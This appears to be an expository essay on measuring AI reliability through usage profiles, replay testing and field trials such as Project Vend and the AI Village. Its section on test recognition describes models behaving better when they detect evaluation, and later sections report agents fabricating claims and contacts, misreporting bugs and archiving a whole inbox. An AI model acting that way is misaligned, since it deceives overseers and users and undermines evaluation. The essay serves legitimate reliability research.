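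Finer categories solve this problem but need much more data. Twenty topics, ten languages, five levels of expertise and four kinds of document make 20 × 10 × 5 × 4 = 4,000 combinations. A sample of 10,000 logged requests would average 2.5 per combination, and many combinations would have none.

Zhao suggests using data from similar larger groups to improve estimates for small ones, and using a range of plausible profiles when the data cannot support a single one. A set of categories is useful if it helps predict failures in later use.

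### One request, many wordings

A calculator that ignores spaces gives the same answer to "17+25" and "17 + 25", but a language model might not, as the 76-point effect of prompt format on LLaMA-2-13B showed. Zhao therefore separates a demand, meaning what the user wants done, from the ways users word it.

Let P(d) be the probability of demand *d*, and K(w | d) the probability that these users express it with wording *w*. If θ(d, w) is the probability of failure on that wording, the overall failure probability is

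θ = Σ P(d) Σ K(w | d) θ(d, w)

The inner sum runs over the wordings of one demand, and the outer sum over all demands. Suppose two groups of customers ask a support assistant to cancel an order:

| Wording | Probability of failure | Share in group A | Share in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete sentence | 1% | 70% | 20% |
| Short fragment | 5% | 25% | 30% |
| Two languages mixed | 40% | 5% | 50% |
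| All wordings | | 4.0% fail | 21.7% fail |

Both groups make the same request, but group B's requests fail more than five times as often. A tester who wrote every test as a complete sentence would estimate a 1% failure rate for both.

K is hard to determine. A tester can generate hundreds of paraphrases with a language model but still won't know how often customers use each one, and some paraphrases will change the request. Zhao suggests studying how users have edited and rephrased their own requests, and taking the worst case over a justified range when the frequencies are unknown. If testers sample complete messages from real use, the wordings already appear at their natural frequencies, so a separate allowance for wording would count the same variation twice.

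### What usage records show

The companies that run AI systems have the most detailed records of how people use them. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues published OpenAI's large study of ChatGPT use. According to the summary in United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, practical guidance made up about 29% of use. During the study, information-seeking rose from 14% to 24% and writing fell from 36% to 24%. A test set that matched use at the start of the study would have contained too much writing by the end.

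OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) gives newer figures, for the second quarter of 2026, when more than a billion people were using ChatGPT. The share of messages about creating, analysing or finding images and other media had reached 7.8% worldwide, and more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia. People were more than twice as likely at work as elsewhere to ask ChatGPT to produce something or carry out a task.

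Anthropic measures usage with Clio, a tool that uses a model to label and group conversations so that analysts see totals instead of individual messages. In Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), personal requests rise from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% on weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Anthropic's earlier reports each used a seven-day sample, and an operational profile based on one week in May would have given tax questions far too little weight for April.

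Much of the use is also spread across tasks that are each uncommon. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that the ten most common tasks made up 19% of traffic on Claude.ai in February 2026, down from 24% three months earlier. A tester who covered those ten thoroughly would know little about the other 81% of traffic.

Use of agents is changing even faster. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. The share spent operating software, which includes deploying programs and monitoring systems, rose from 14% to 21%, and the combined share for writing and data analysis roughly doubled to 20%. In a typical session, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it.

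Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how users' supervision changes with experience. By default at the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to automatic approval for the whole session about 20% of the time, and those with 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users stop checking every action and instead watch for trouble.

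This affects reliability because a person who approves each action can stop a mistake before it does harm. The same request can therefore end in a failure for one user and a harmless correction for another. These figures describe an older set-up. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing manual approval with an automated check by default on most individual and team plans (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

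How people use a model depends on the product as well as the user. According to the June index, the median chat that produces a blog post has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produces one has a single human prompt. A reliability estimate from one product therefore can't be applied directly to the other, even for the same model and kind of task.

### What the records leave out

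Usage records can show how likely each kind of task is, but they seldom show whether the task succeeded. Anthropic does not know whether people kept or discarded the code Claude Code wrote. Its success rates come from a model's reading of the transcript, partly supported by signs such as passing tests, so a mistake the user discovers a week later would not appear.

Counting tool calls instead of tasks can also mislead. Nearly half of agents' tool calls through Anthropic's public API, the service that lets customers build on its models, are for software engineering. But suppose a coding task takes 20 tool calls and any other task takes five. Then 200 calls split evenly between the two would come from five coding tasks and 20 other tasks, so coding would make up only 20% of tasks. Anthropic acknowledges that its sample over-represents work with many calls, but it cannot correct for this because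 it has no reliable way to link separate API requests into sessions.

OpenAI's figures for Codex, its coding agent, have a similar problem. *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that in May 2026, 80.6% of sampled individual users made at least one request for work that would take a person more than 30 minutes. This share of users is a poor guide to how common such requests are. If every user made 100 requests that month, it would be enough for 1.6% of requests to be for work this long. The durations are also a model's estimates, which OpenAI describes as directional.

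The published data omit most rare tasks because Anthropic protects privacy by leaving out groups of actions that come from too few tool calls or customers. Only 0.8% of the tool calls appeared to be irreversible, but these may include many of the most serious failures. Some of the riskiest actions may not be real, because Anthropic cannot tell whether an agent's financial trades went through and suspects that many apparent data thefts were security tests.

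The largest gap is private deployment. OpenAI's ChatGPT figures cover accounts that individuals generally manage, not those that organisations run, and OpenAI's *2026Q1 update* (2026) excludes Codex from its analysis of workplace use. Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions excludes non-interactive use, in which a program starts the agent and nobody takes part, although such use is a substantial share of activity. When customers build their own agents on its models, Anthropic may not see whether a person reviews the results later.

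A company that deploys an agent can get much of this missing information from its own logs. The public figures are more useful as a warning that profiles change quickly than as a profile to copy.

### Calculating reliability from a profile

Some methods for assessing reliability take the operational profile as an input. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) present one, HIP-LLM, in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*. They define reliability as the probability of completing the next *n* tasks without a failure. If the tasks are independent, this is *p*ⁿ, where *p* is the probability of success on a random task.

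HIP-LLM calculates *p* in two stages. It takes a weighted average of the success rates for related kinds of task, such as two kinds of programming, and then a weighted average of the results across broad areas, such as coding and reasoning. The profile supplies the weights at both stages.

The table applies two profiles to several models' scores on two sets of reading questions. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about short passages, and RACE-H has multiple-choice questions at high-school level. In the first profile, 80% of a user's questions resemble BoolQ and 20% resemble RACE-H. The second profile reverses these shares.

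| | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Score on BoolQ | 90.9% | 90.0% |
| Score on RACE-H | 55.2% | 84.0% |
| Success rate, 80/20 mix | 83.8% | 88.8% |
| Success rate, 20/80 mix | 62.3% | 85.2% |
| Ten successes in a row, 80/20 mix | 17% | 30% |
| Ten successes in a row, 20/80 mix | 0.9% | 20% |

The change of profile cuts GPT-4o's chance of ten successes in a row by a factor of 19, and Sonnet's by only a third. A company unsure of its profile is therefore safer with a model whose success rate is similar on every kind of task. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues found the same contrast when they varied the share of RACE-H questions from 10% to 90%.

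GPT-4o's 55.2% needs some caution. The smaller GPT-4o mini scored 82% on the same questions. The paper's description of its fitted results also ranks GPT-4o above Claude Haiku 3.5 on RACE-H, but its table of raw scores puts Haiku ahead, 86% to 55%, so either the description or the table may contain an error. The arithmetic shows how the profile matters for any model with two scores this uneven, but it is weak evidence about GPT-4o itself.

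HIP-LLM is a Bayesian method that also allows for uncertainty about the success rates. The assessor gives a range of prior beliefs instead of a single one, and the method reports the range of results. If a model fails 3 of 10 tests, and the assessor's prior beliefs are equivalent to one to three earlier failures and one to three earlier successes, the estimated failure rate lies between 4/14 and 6/14, or 29% and 43%. After 300 failures in 1,000 tests, the range is only 30.0% to 30.2%, because the data outweigh the prior.

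Such a range does not protect against a wrong profile. One simulation, with a true success rate of 58.6%, used weights proportional to the sizes of the data sets instead of the true profile. HIP-LLM's central estimates ranged from 57.1% to 57.5%, all below the true value. A simpler method with a single prior gave 57.3%, so the range made little difference to the error.

The main experiments used the same kind of weights, with 85% on reading questions and 15% on coding, because the reading benchmarks contain more questions. The paper presents these weights only as stand-ins for real use. HIP-LLM covers only tasks that each start in a fresh session. It excludes agents whose earlier actions affect later tasks, because the formula pⁿ requires the tasks to be independent.

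### Allowing for uncertainty about the profile

A company that estimates its profile from a log has only a sample of its users' requests. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, extend HIP-LLM to systems of several agents and add a method for this uncertainty, the imprecise Dirichlet model. If *m* of the *M* requests in a log belong to a certain category, the expected share of that category lies between

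m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s)

Here *s* is the weight of the assessor's prior beliefs, measured in requests. The lower limit assumes that all of this weight belongs to other categories, and the upper limit assumes that it all belongs to this one. The table applies the formula with *s* = 2 to logs in which a fifth of the questions resemble RACE-H, and gives the resulting range for GPT-4o's success rate.

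| Requests in the log | Share of harder questions | GPT-4o's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.7% to 33.3% | 79% to 85% |
| 100 | 19.6% to 21.6% | 83.2% to 83.9% |
| 1,000 | 20.0% to 20.2% | 83.7% to 83.8% |

If a category never appears in a log of 100 requests, the formula still puts its share between 0 and 2%, so the assessor cannot ignore that category. But these ranges measure only the effect of prior beliefs, and chance in the sample adds much more uncertainty. If 20 of 100 requests are hard, an ordinary 95% confidence interval for their share runs from about 13% to 29%.

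Tunctürk and colleagues applied their method to an AI system that reads the European Chemicals Agency's web page on a substance and returns the hazard statements it lists. They gave three models saved pages for nine substances, two with one hazard statement and seven with several, and ran each model ten times on each page. They counted an answer as correct only if it matched the agency's list exactly. They then combined the three models' answers by majority vote.

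They set the profile at 20% single-statement substances and 80% multi-statement ones instead of estimating it from a log, so they did not use the Dirichlet formula to produce their results.

| System | Failures, one statement | Failures, several statements | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 20 | 0 of 70 | 0.05% to 3.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0 of 18 | 7 of 69 | 8.2% to 12.6% |
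| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0 of 20 | 30 of 70 | 33.9% to 37.7% |
| Majority vote | 0 of 20 | 1 of 70 | 1.2% to 5.0% |

Voting corrected 36 of the 37 failures by single models, but it was not clearly better than GPT-5-mini alone. Its one failure came when a server error removed Gemini's answer and one of the two remaining models left out a statement. If the software that counts the votes also failed on 5% of requests, voting would lose most of its advantage over Gemini.

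These ranges are too narrow because ten runs on the same substance are not ten independent tests. The researchers used the three models' separate results to predict a failure probability of 3.6% to 6.2% for the vote. When they counted each substance once, the predicted range widened to 5% to 41%.

Letting the profile's share of single-statement substances vary from 5% to 35% widened the predicted range from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points, so the test evidence contributed more uncertainty than the profile did. That finding is specific to this system, which fails at fairly similar rates on both kinds of substance. For GPT-4o's reading scores, the same 30-point change in the mix would move the success rate by almost 11 points.

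In the case study, the researchers sorted substances into categories by the number of hazard statements, which is part of the answer the system is supposed to find. A company could not sort its log this way without already knowing the answers, so it would need a feature that is visible in the request, such as the size of the molecule.

### Replaying real traffic

A developer with access to real conversations can test on a sample of them instead of using categories. OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* describes a method in which the developer takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last reply, generates a new one with the candidate model, and checks it for unwanted behaviour. The proportion of replies with that behaviour is a forecast of how often users will encounter it. After release, the developer can check the forecast by making the same measurement on live traffic.

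This replay method is operational testing, with demands and wordings occurring as often as they do in real use. In a post about the method, the researchers report a study of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. For the kinds of unwanted behaviour whose rate in real use had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. A set of deliberately challenging prompts did so 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The 92% figure covers only the direction of large changes, so it does not show that the predicted rates were accurate enough to support a numerical claim.

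*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the paper behind the post, keeps challenging prompts for situations that are very rare in real traffic. Software testing makes the same division between debug testing and operational testing.

When a long conversation is replayed, everything before the last reply comes from an exchange with the old model. If the new model had made a different suggestion at the start, the user might have taken the conversation elsewhere, and the replay cannot show where. Replay also supplies realistic demands but no oracle to judge whether the replies are acceptable. A replay before OpenAI's April 2025 update would have missed the update's sycophancy unless somebody had thought to check for it.

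Outside researchers rarely have access to private logs, so OpenAI tested whether public conversations could replace them. It took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and generated new final replies with five of its models. It then graded these replies for 19 kinds of misbehaviour and compared the results with recent private traffic. People shared the WildChat conversations voluntarily, so sensitive uses are probably under-represented, and the ways people use AI have changed since the conversations were collected. OpenAI concluded that public data is a useful starting point for an audit but cannot replace representative traffic.

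Agents are harder to replay, because repeating a conversation could repeat a payment or delete a file. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes testing customer-service agents with simulated customers. The agent chooses its tools as usual, but any tool that would change a record returns an artificial response. The simulation ran 100 conversations in under ten minutes and caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration before they affected customers. It cannot find delays, failures in the real tools, or errors that persist from one conversation to the next.

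### When a model recognises a test

An AI model can sometimes detect from a request's content that it is probably being tested, and then behave differently. Its test results would then be a poor guide to its behaviour in use, even if the test had the right mix of tasks.

Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised test situations 58% of the time, compared with 22% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.1. It also reports that when Anthropic suppressed some of the internal features associated with this recognition, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned less often that it was being tested, and its rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. These figures are second-hand and depend on which tests the researchers used, so they are better evidence that the problem exists than of its size.

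In the worst case, a model never breaks a company's rules in a test it recognises. Suppose such a model breaks them on 1% of real tasks and recognises 58% of tests. It would break the rules in 0.42 × 1% = 0.42% of tests. If it passed 3,000 tests, only about 1,260 would provide evidence about its behaviour in use, so the result would support an upper limit of 0.24% on its rate of rule-breaking, instead of 0.1%.

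Neither more tests of the same kind nor reweighting would remove the bias, because the measured failure rate within each category is wrong. The effect is probably largest for failures of conduct, such as hiding a mistake or exceeding permissions. A model that does not know how to solve a problem will usually fail whether or not it recognises the test.

A model is less likely to recognize a replayed conversation as a test because it comes from a real user. In the GPT-5.4 study, simulated traffic was much closer to real use on measures of test recognition than traditional tests, which were often visibly artificial. A simulated tool that returns implausible data could still reveal the test. To check whether test recognition skewed the results, the developer can compare the forecast with the failure rate after release, although a gap could also mean that users have changed what they ask for.

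## What field trials of agents can supply

In a field trial, an agent does real work in an uncontrolled setting while its operators record its behaviour. This seems to avoid two problems with other tests. A replayed conversation cannot show how users would have reacted to a different answer, and a model may recognise an artificial task as a test. Because real users set the tasks in a field trial, requests should have their natural wording and frequency. The record could then supply a failure rate for the current version and an operational profile for testing the next one.

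This works only under six conditions:

1. The trial's users and tasks resemble those the agent will meet later.
2. The operators record exposure, so that they can divide failures by the amount of use.
3. Somebody notices the failures.
4. The trial lasts long enough to include rare demands.
5. Supervision does not hide failures that would occur without it.
6. People do not change how they use the agent as they learn what it can do.

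### Project Vend

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the first phase of a trial in which an agent ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. In that phase, which lasted about a month, the agent used Claude Sonnet 3.7 and lost money. Employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

Anthropic's account of phase two, also titled *Project Vend* (2025), covers the following months. Anthropic switched Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later to Sonnet 4.5, and gave it a customer database, a web browser and a record of what each item had cost. It also added a second machine in San Francisco and one each in New York and London. A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive and set sales targets, and a third agent designed merchandise. During this phase, loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

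Claudius still made serious mistakes. An employee asked for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both Claudius and Seymour Cash were ready to go ahead when another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage.

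Anthropic's published account doesn't include enough data to calculate a failure rate. It gives profits and the best-selling products, but not how many requests customers made or how many of them Claudius handled badly. The closest it comes to a rate is its count of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently. Seymour Cash refused more than 100 of these and approved about eight times as many, so it refused about 11% of at least 900. The account doesn't identify which approvals were mistakes. Both agents ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic found that they shared many blind spots.

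The company could probably calculate a rate for one kind of failure, sales below cost, from its own accounts. It would have to decide which version of the agents the rate described, because Anthropic changed their tools and instructions throughout and writes that the two phases are not clearly separated.

The customers were also unusual. Many were Anthropic employees who enjoyed trying to trick the shopkeeper, Claudius. Anthropic later gave Claudius to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who found creative ways to get free goods. This was debug testing in a real setting, which is good for finding weaknesses, but an ordinary office would produce a different mix of requests.

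### The AI Village

AI Digest, a charity that explains AI to the public, has run a longer trial, the AI Village, since April 2025. Its agents, built on models from several companies, share a group chat, and each has its own computer with internet access. *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* (Tekofsky) covers the first nine months, when 19 models pursued 16 goals, such as raising money for charity and selling merchandise. By mid-2026, more than 15 agents were running for 20 hours a week, according to *How the AI Village works* (Binksmith).

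AI Digest's *AI Village dataset* is a far more complete record than Project Vend's. It contains about 37,000 computer sessions and 1.14 million turns, with screenshots. It also lists the model behind each agent and includes a dated log of changes to the surrounding software. AI Digest rarely removes an agent when a newer model arrives, so some models have stayed in the trial for many months.

A failure rate from a field trial depends on how the hours are counted. AI Digest's timeline lists 15 "agent hours" for a goal that ran for five days in autumn 2025. The agents worked three hours a day, so the figure appears to be clock time. About seven agents were running, so the total was closer to 105 agent-hours, and dividing failures by 15 would overstate the rate per agent-hour about sevenfold.

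The dataset has no labels for success or failure, and the agents' own reports cannot replace them. AI Digest warns that agents sometimes misreport events. According to a model-written summary on the timeline, 48% of the software bugs that agents reported during one week could not be reproduced. Human review has limits too. Binksmith acknowledges that the organisers miss much of what the agents do, and Xingyu Zhao cites a study by Zhou and colleagues in which participants overlooked some of the language models' wrong answers, particularly on difficult questions.

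A field trial can supply a failure rate if someone goes back and counts the failures. Tekofsky reports a review of 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning, which found 64 cases where an agent stated an intention to fabricate information and then did so. That count leaves out falsehoods with no stated intention, which were apparently much more common in some tasks. For example, agents built on Claude models tried to send about 300 emails promoting their projects, and most of these contained invented claims, such as partnerships with charities. The failure rate therefore depends on the kind of falsehood and the unit of exposure. It is about 0.06% per summary for fabrications with a stated intention, and more than 50% per email for invented claims.

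To estimate a more general rate, people would have to check a random sample of sessions against the screenshots. If they checked 1,000 sessions and 100 had failed, the estimate would be 10%, with a 95% interval of about 8% to 12%. But the dataset covers 31 agents, so the sample would include only about 32 sessions for each. Three failures in 32 sessions are consistent with any rate from 2% to 25%, a range too wide for comparing versions.

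Even these intervals assume independent sessions, but one agent's error can affect others. In 2025 an agent built on OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and convinced the other agents that the list existed, and every agent lost more than eight hours as a result. Another, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, spent most of two weeks failing to list a product for sale because it kept clicking in the wrong place. An assessor could count that as one failed goal or as hundreds of failed turns.

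The greater difficulty is that AI Digest, rather than ordinary users, chooses the Village's goals. It usually sets a new one each week and deliberately varies them. A failure rate for these goals would describe how well the agents perform on them. It could support a claim about office work only if a company reweighted the sessions to match its own operational profile, and many of the company's tasks would have no counterpart in the Village.

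### Supervision and novelty

In both trials, people blocked some actions before they could do harm. Claudius could not make payments, so a human had to check every purchase. Village agents must ask for approval before contacting strangers. AI Digest introduced this rule after finding that the agents often overestimated how useful their messages would be.

These checks are sensible, but they change what the trial measures. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 purchases, 100 of them wrong, and reviewers reject 80 of the wrong ones. The trial records 20 bad purchases, a failure rate of 0.2%. If the company then removes the check, the rate rises to 1% with no change in the agent. By logging rejected proposals, the company could report failure rates both for the agent alone and for the agent with its reviewers.

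The way people use an agent also changes. Anthropic noticed that employees' attempts to trick Claudius tailed off after many months, perhaps because the novelty had worn off. Suppose a shop agent fails on 20% of tricks and 1% of ordinary requests. Its overall failure rate is 10.5% if half of all requests are tricks and 2.9% if a tenth are. Fitting a growth model to its failures as tricks became rarer would suggest rapid improvement, even though the agent had not improved.

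Anthropic says better instructions helped stop unwise discounts, as did customers tiring of asking for deals. The totals alone are not enough to separate the two effects. If the operators had labeled each request as a trick or an ordinary purchase, they could have compared failure rates within each group.

The Village offers a rare repeat of the same task. In spring 2025, its agents raised $1,984 for charity. A second attempt, with newer models and a similar number of hours, raised $510 (Tekofsky, 2026, *More capable AI, less money raised*). The new agents were more capable and produced several websites, a promotional video and a quiz. But AI Digest had closed the group chat to the public, whose interest had been the main source of donations in 2025, and an AI-run fundraiser was no longer a novelty. The agents also aimed most of their publicity at other AI agents.

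The amount raised fell by 74% even though the agents got better, so the first result poorly predicted the second. Money raised is not a failure rate, but the same problem can affect any measure of success that depends on how people respond to an agent.

### How many tasks it takes to meet a rare demand

If a demand makes up a share *p* of use, the probability that it never appears in *n* independent tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. A trial of 1,000 tasks therefore has a 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 90% chance of missing a demand that occurs once in 10,000 tasks. The table gives this chance for demands of different frequencies.

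| Tasks in the trial | One in 1,000 | One in 10,000 | One in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 10,000 | below 0.01% | 37% | 90% |
| 30,000 | below 0.01% | 5% | 74% |
| 300,000 | below 0.01% | below 0.01% | 5% |

A trial needs about 30,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of encountering a one-in-10,000 demand at least once. An office agent that handles 100 tasks a day would take 300 days to complete that many, and its developer would probably have replaced the model several times by then. A single encounter gives little evidence about how the agent handles the demand, because an agent that fails on it half the time has an even chance of getting it right that time.

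For seasonal demands, such as tax questions, the dates of the trial matter more than the number of tasks.

Rare demands matter more when there are many of them. Suppose an agent's users make 200 kinds of request that each occur once in 10,000 tasks, so that together they make up 2% of use. A trial of 1,000 tasks will include about 19 of the 200 kinds and miss the other 181, which make up 1.8% of use.

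### Estimating the share of use that a trial has missed

An operator does not know how many kinds of demand exist, but can still estimate how much of the profile the trial has missed. The Good–Turing estimate, which takes its name from the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses only the number of kinds seen exactly once:

unseen share ≈ N₁/n

Here *N₁* is the number of kinds of demand that occurred once in the trial, and *n* is the total number of tasks.

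This works because the next task after the trial should have nearly the same chance of being of a new kind as the last task in a shuffled record of the trial. In a record of 1,000 tasks, the last task's kind is absent from the other 999 only if it occurs exactly once. If 18 kinds occur once, the chance that the last task is of a new kind is 18/1,000, or 1.8%.

In the example above, about 18 of the 19 rare kinds that appear will appear exactly once. The estimated unseen share is therefore 1.8%, which matches the true share. The standard error is about 0.4 percentage points, so the operator could reasonably report that between 1% and 2.7% of use is of kinds the trial did not record.

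This figure does not add directly to the failure rate. If the 1,000 tasks are a random sample of use and none fails, the rule from earlier still supports a claim that fewer than 0.3% of all tasks, counting those of unseen kinds, will fail. About 20 of the 1,000 tasks were of rare kinds, and if the agent usually failed on such tasks, it would almost certainly have failed on some of those 20.

The unseen share matters when the operator turns the trial into a list of demands and uses the list to test later versions. Those tests will leave out about 1.8% of use. If the next version handles all 181 missing kinds of demand badly, the tests will not detect it.

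The estimate also depends on how the operator divides demands into kinds. If every differently worded message counts as a separate kind, nearly every kind occurs only once and the estimate approaches 100%. If the only kinds are "writing" and "coding", the estimate is zero.

Good–Turing also assumes that tasks arrive independently from a fixed profile. If one customer sends the same unusual request three times, that kind of request no longer counts as seen once, and the estimate comes out too low. Counting each customer's repeated request only once reduces this error.

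The demands in the AI Village are not a random sample of what customers would ask for. Its timeline lists 19 goals up to November 2025. Six of them left the agents free to do as they liked, and the other 13 each appeared once, so the estimated chance that the next goal will be of a new kind is 13/19, or 68%. That fairly describes how often AI Digest sets a new kind of goal, but it can't be used to estimate how often customers would.

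### One site or many users

Adding participants to a trial may not solve the problem of unusual users. Huxiu's article *AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (2026) describes a four-week trial of matchmaking agents in a temporary community in California in June 2026. Each of 239 residents had an agent that looked for people its owner might like to meet and consulted those people's agents. The agents suggested 572 meetings, and both people accepted in 147 cases.

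The 26% acceptance rate has a proper denominator and depends on the judgement of the people the agents served, but it is not a success rate, because a resident may turn down a sensible suggestion. Huxiu also reports that agents invented information in personal profiles. The organisers could have measured how often this happened by asking every owner to check the profile. The 239 participants had all chosen to join the same community, so they may have more in common than an agent's later customers will.

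*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a trial with better records of one kind of output. For twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 laboratories wrote studies and reviewed one another's work. The trial began in one laboratory, then grew to five and later 35. The agents kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files behind them. An automatic check could find what share of these numbers do not match their files. This would measure how often results are misreported, but it would miss badly designed experiments whose numbers were reported correctly.

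A staged release, which starts with a small share of a product's users, spreads the same amount of use over many more people. The formula for repeated runs gives the benefit if we treat each site or customer as a group of related tasks. Suppose the correlation between the outcomes of tasks from the same source is 0.05. If ten offices each set an agent 1,000 tasks, the 10,000 results carry about as much information as 200 independent tasks. If 1,000 customers set ten tasks each, they carry about as much as 6,900. Data from a single office can't be used to estimate how much offices differ, so the failure rate applies only to that office.

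A staged release also reaches rare demands sooner. If a service handles a million tasks a day, 1% of its users will generate about 10,000 of them. A one-in-10,000 demand will then appear about once a day, and has a 95% chance of appearing within three days. For this to work, the developer should choose the first users at random, because people who volunteer for early access may be more skilled or more forgiving than the rest.

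The disadvantage is that nobody can watch so many tasks closely. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each, 1,000 tasks from one office take 83 hours, or about two weeks' work for one person. A release that handles 10,000 tasks a day would need more than 800 hours of review for each day. If reviewers instead read one task in 100, they have an 82% chance of missing every instance of a failure that occurs 20 times. A large release therefore depends on an automatic oracle, which finds only the failures its designers thought to look for. It is sensible to start with a small trial in which people read everything, then use a staged release to count the kinds of failure they found.

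### Incidents without denominators

Public collections of AI failures cannot replace trials as a source of failure rates, because they list failures without the amount of use in which those failures occurred. The best known, the AI Incident Database, draws mainly on news reports, according to Zheng and colleagues.

Pan and colleagues give the example of Air Canada's chatbot, which gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. That one error would be a failure rate of 2% if the chatbot had answered 50 questions on the subject, or 0.002% if it had answered 50,000. The incident is equally consistent with both rates.

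Ranking products by incident count can reverse their order by incident rate. Suppose a database lists 12 incidents for agent A, which has completed three million tasks, and four for agent B, which has completed 200,000. A has three times as many incidents, but its rate is four per million tasks, compared with 20 per million for B.

The number of recorded incidents also depends on what share of failures become public. If journalists report one in ten of A's failures and only one in 100 of B's, the true rates are 40 and 2,000 per million, and B fails 50 times as often. A rise in recorded incidents from one year to the next may likewise reflect more use or more press attention.

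Pan and colleagues therefore use incident reports only to classify causes, not to calculate rates. After examining what else was publicly available, they concluded in September 2026 that no field repository yet recorded each agent failure together with the system's exposure, software versions and operating conditions. Most studies of agents use simulated tasks or deliberately introduced faults, so their results need to be confirmed in the field before they can support estimates of failure rates.

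The AI Village dataset comes closest, since it records exposure and versions, but someone would still have to identify the failures. That work may have begun, since AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers* page advertises grants of $1,000 to $6,000 for people who study the data and write up their findings. Companies that sell agents hold much larger records, but Zheng and colleagues note that industrial reliability data are often proprietary and sensitive. These companies have published nothing comparable to the disengagement and mileage reports that California requires from companies testing self-driving cars.

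### Failures and demands that nobody listed

Tekofsky describes the events of the Village as "existence proofs" rather than controlled measurements. A single event is enough to show that a failure can happen, even without a denominator. Field trials are very good at producing such events.

Field trials can reveal behavior that a tester working from a list of likely software faults would have little reason to look for. In the Village, Gemini 3 Pro once reached an empty inbox by archiving every email. In a chess tournament, the only agents to win by checkmate used Stockfish, a chess program, to choose their moves. A group of agents designed an experiment on human trust and recruited 39 participants, but left out the conditions they were supposed to compare. When AI Digest asked for acts of kindness, the agents sent unsolicited thank-you emails, which some recipients regarded as spam.

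Some of the discoveries led directly to improvements. Claudius had been quoting low prices and optimistic delivery times as soon as customers asked for a product. Anthropic instructed it to check both with its research tools first, and considers this one of its most effective changes.

Trials also reveal demands to add to the operational profile. A profile for an office shop would probably include purchases, refunds and restocking, but not a request for an onion contract or for the gold bars that Anthropic's employees also tried to buy below market value. Once developers know that such requests occur, they can write 100 variations and measure how often the agent accepts an unlawful or ruinous deal.

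A field trial gives only a rough estimate of how much weight a rare kind of request should get. If a kind of request appears once in a trial of 1,000 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its share of use runs from about 0.003% to 0.6%, a range of more than 200 to one. If the agent always fails on such requests, their contribution to the overall failure rate is uncertain by the same factor. Narrowing the range takes more trial tasks, which must come from the same users if the estimate is for them.
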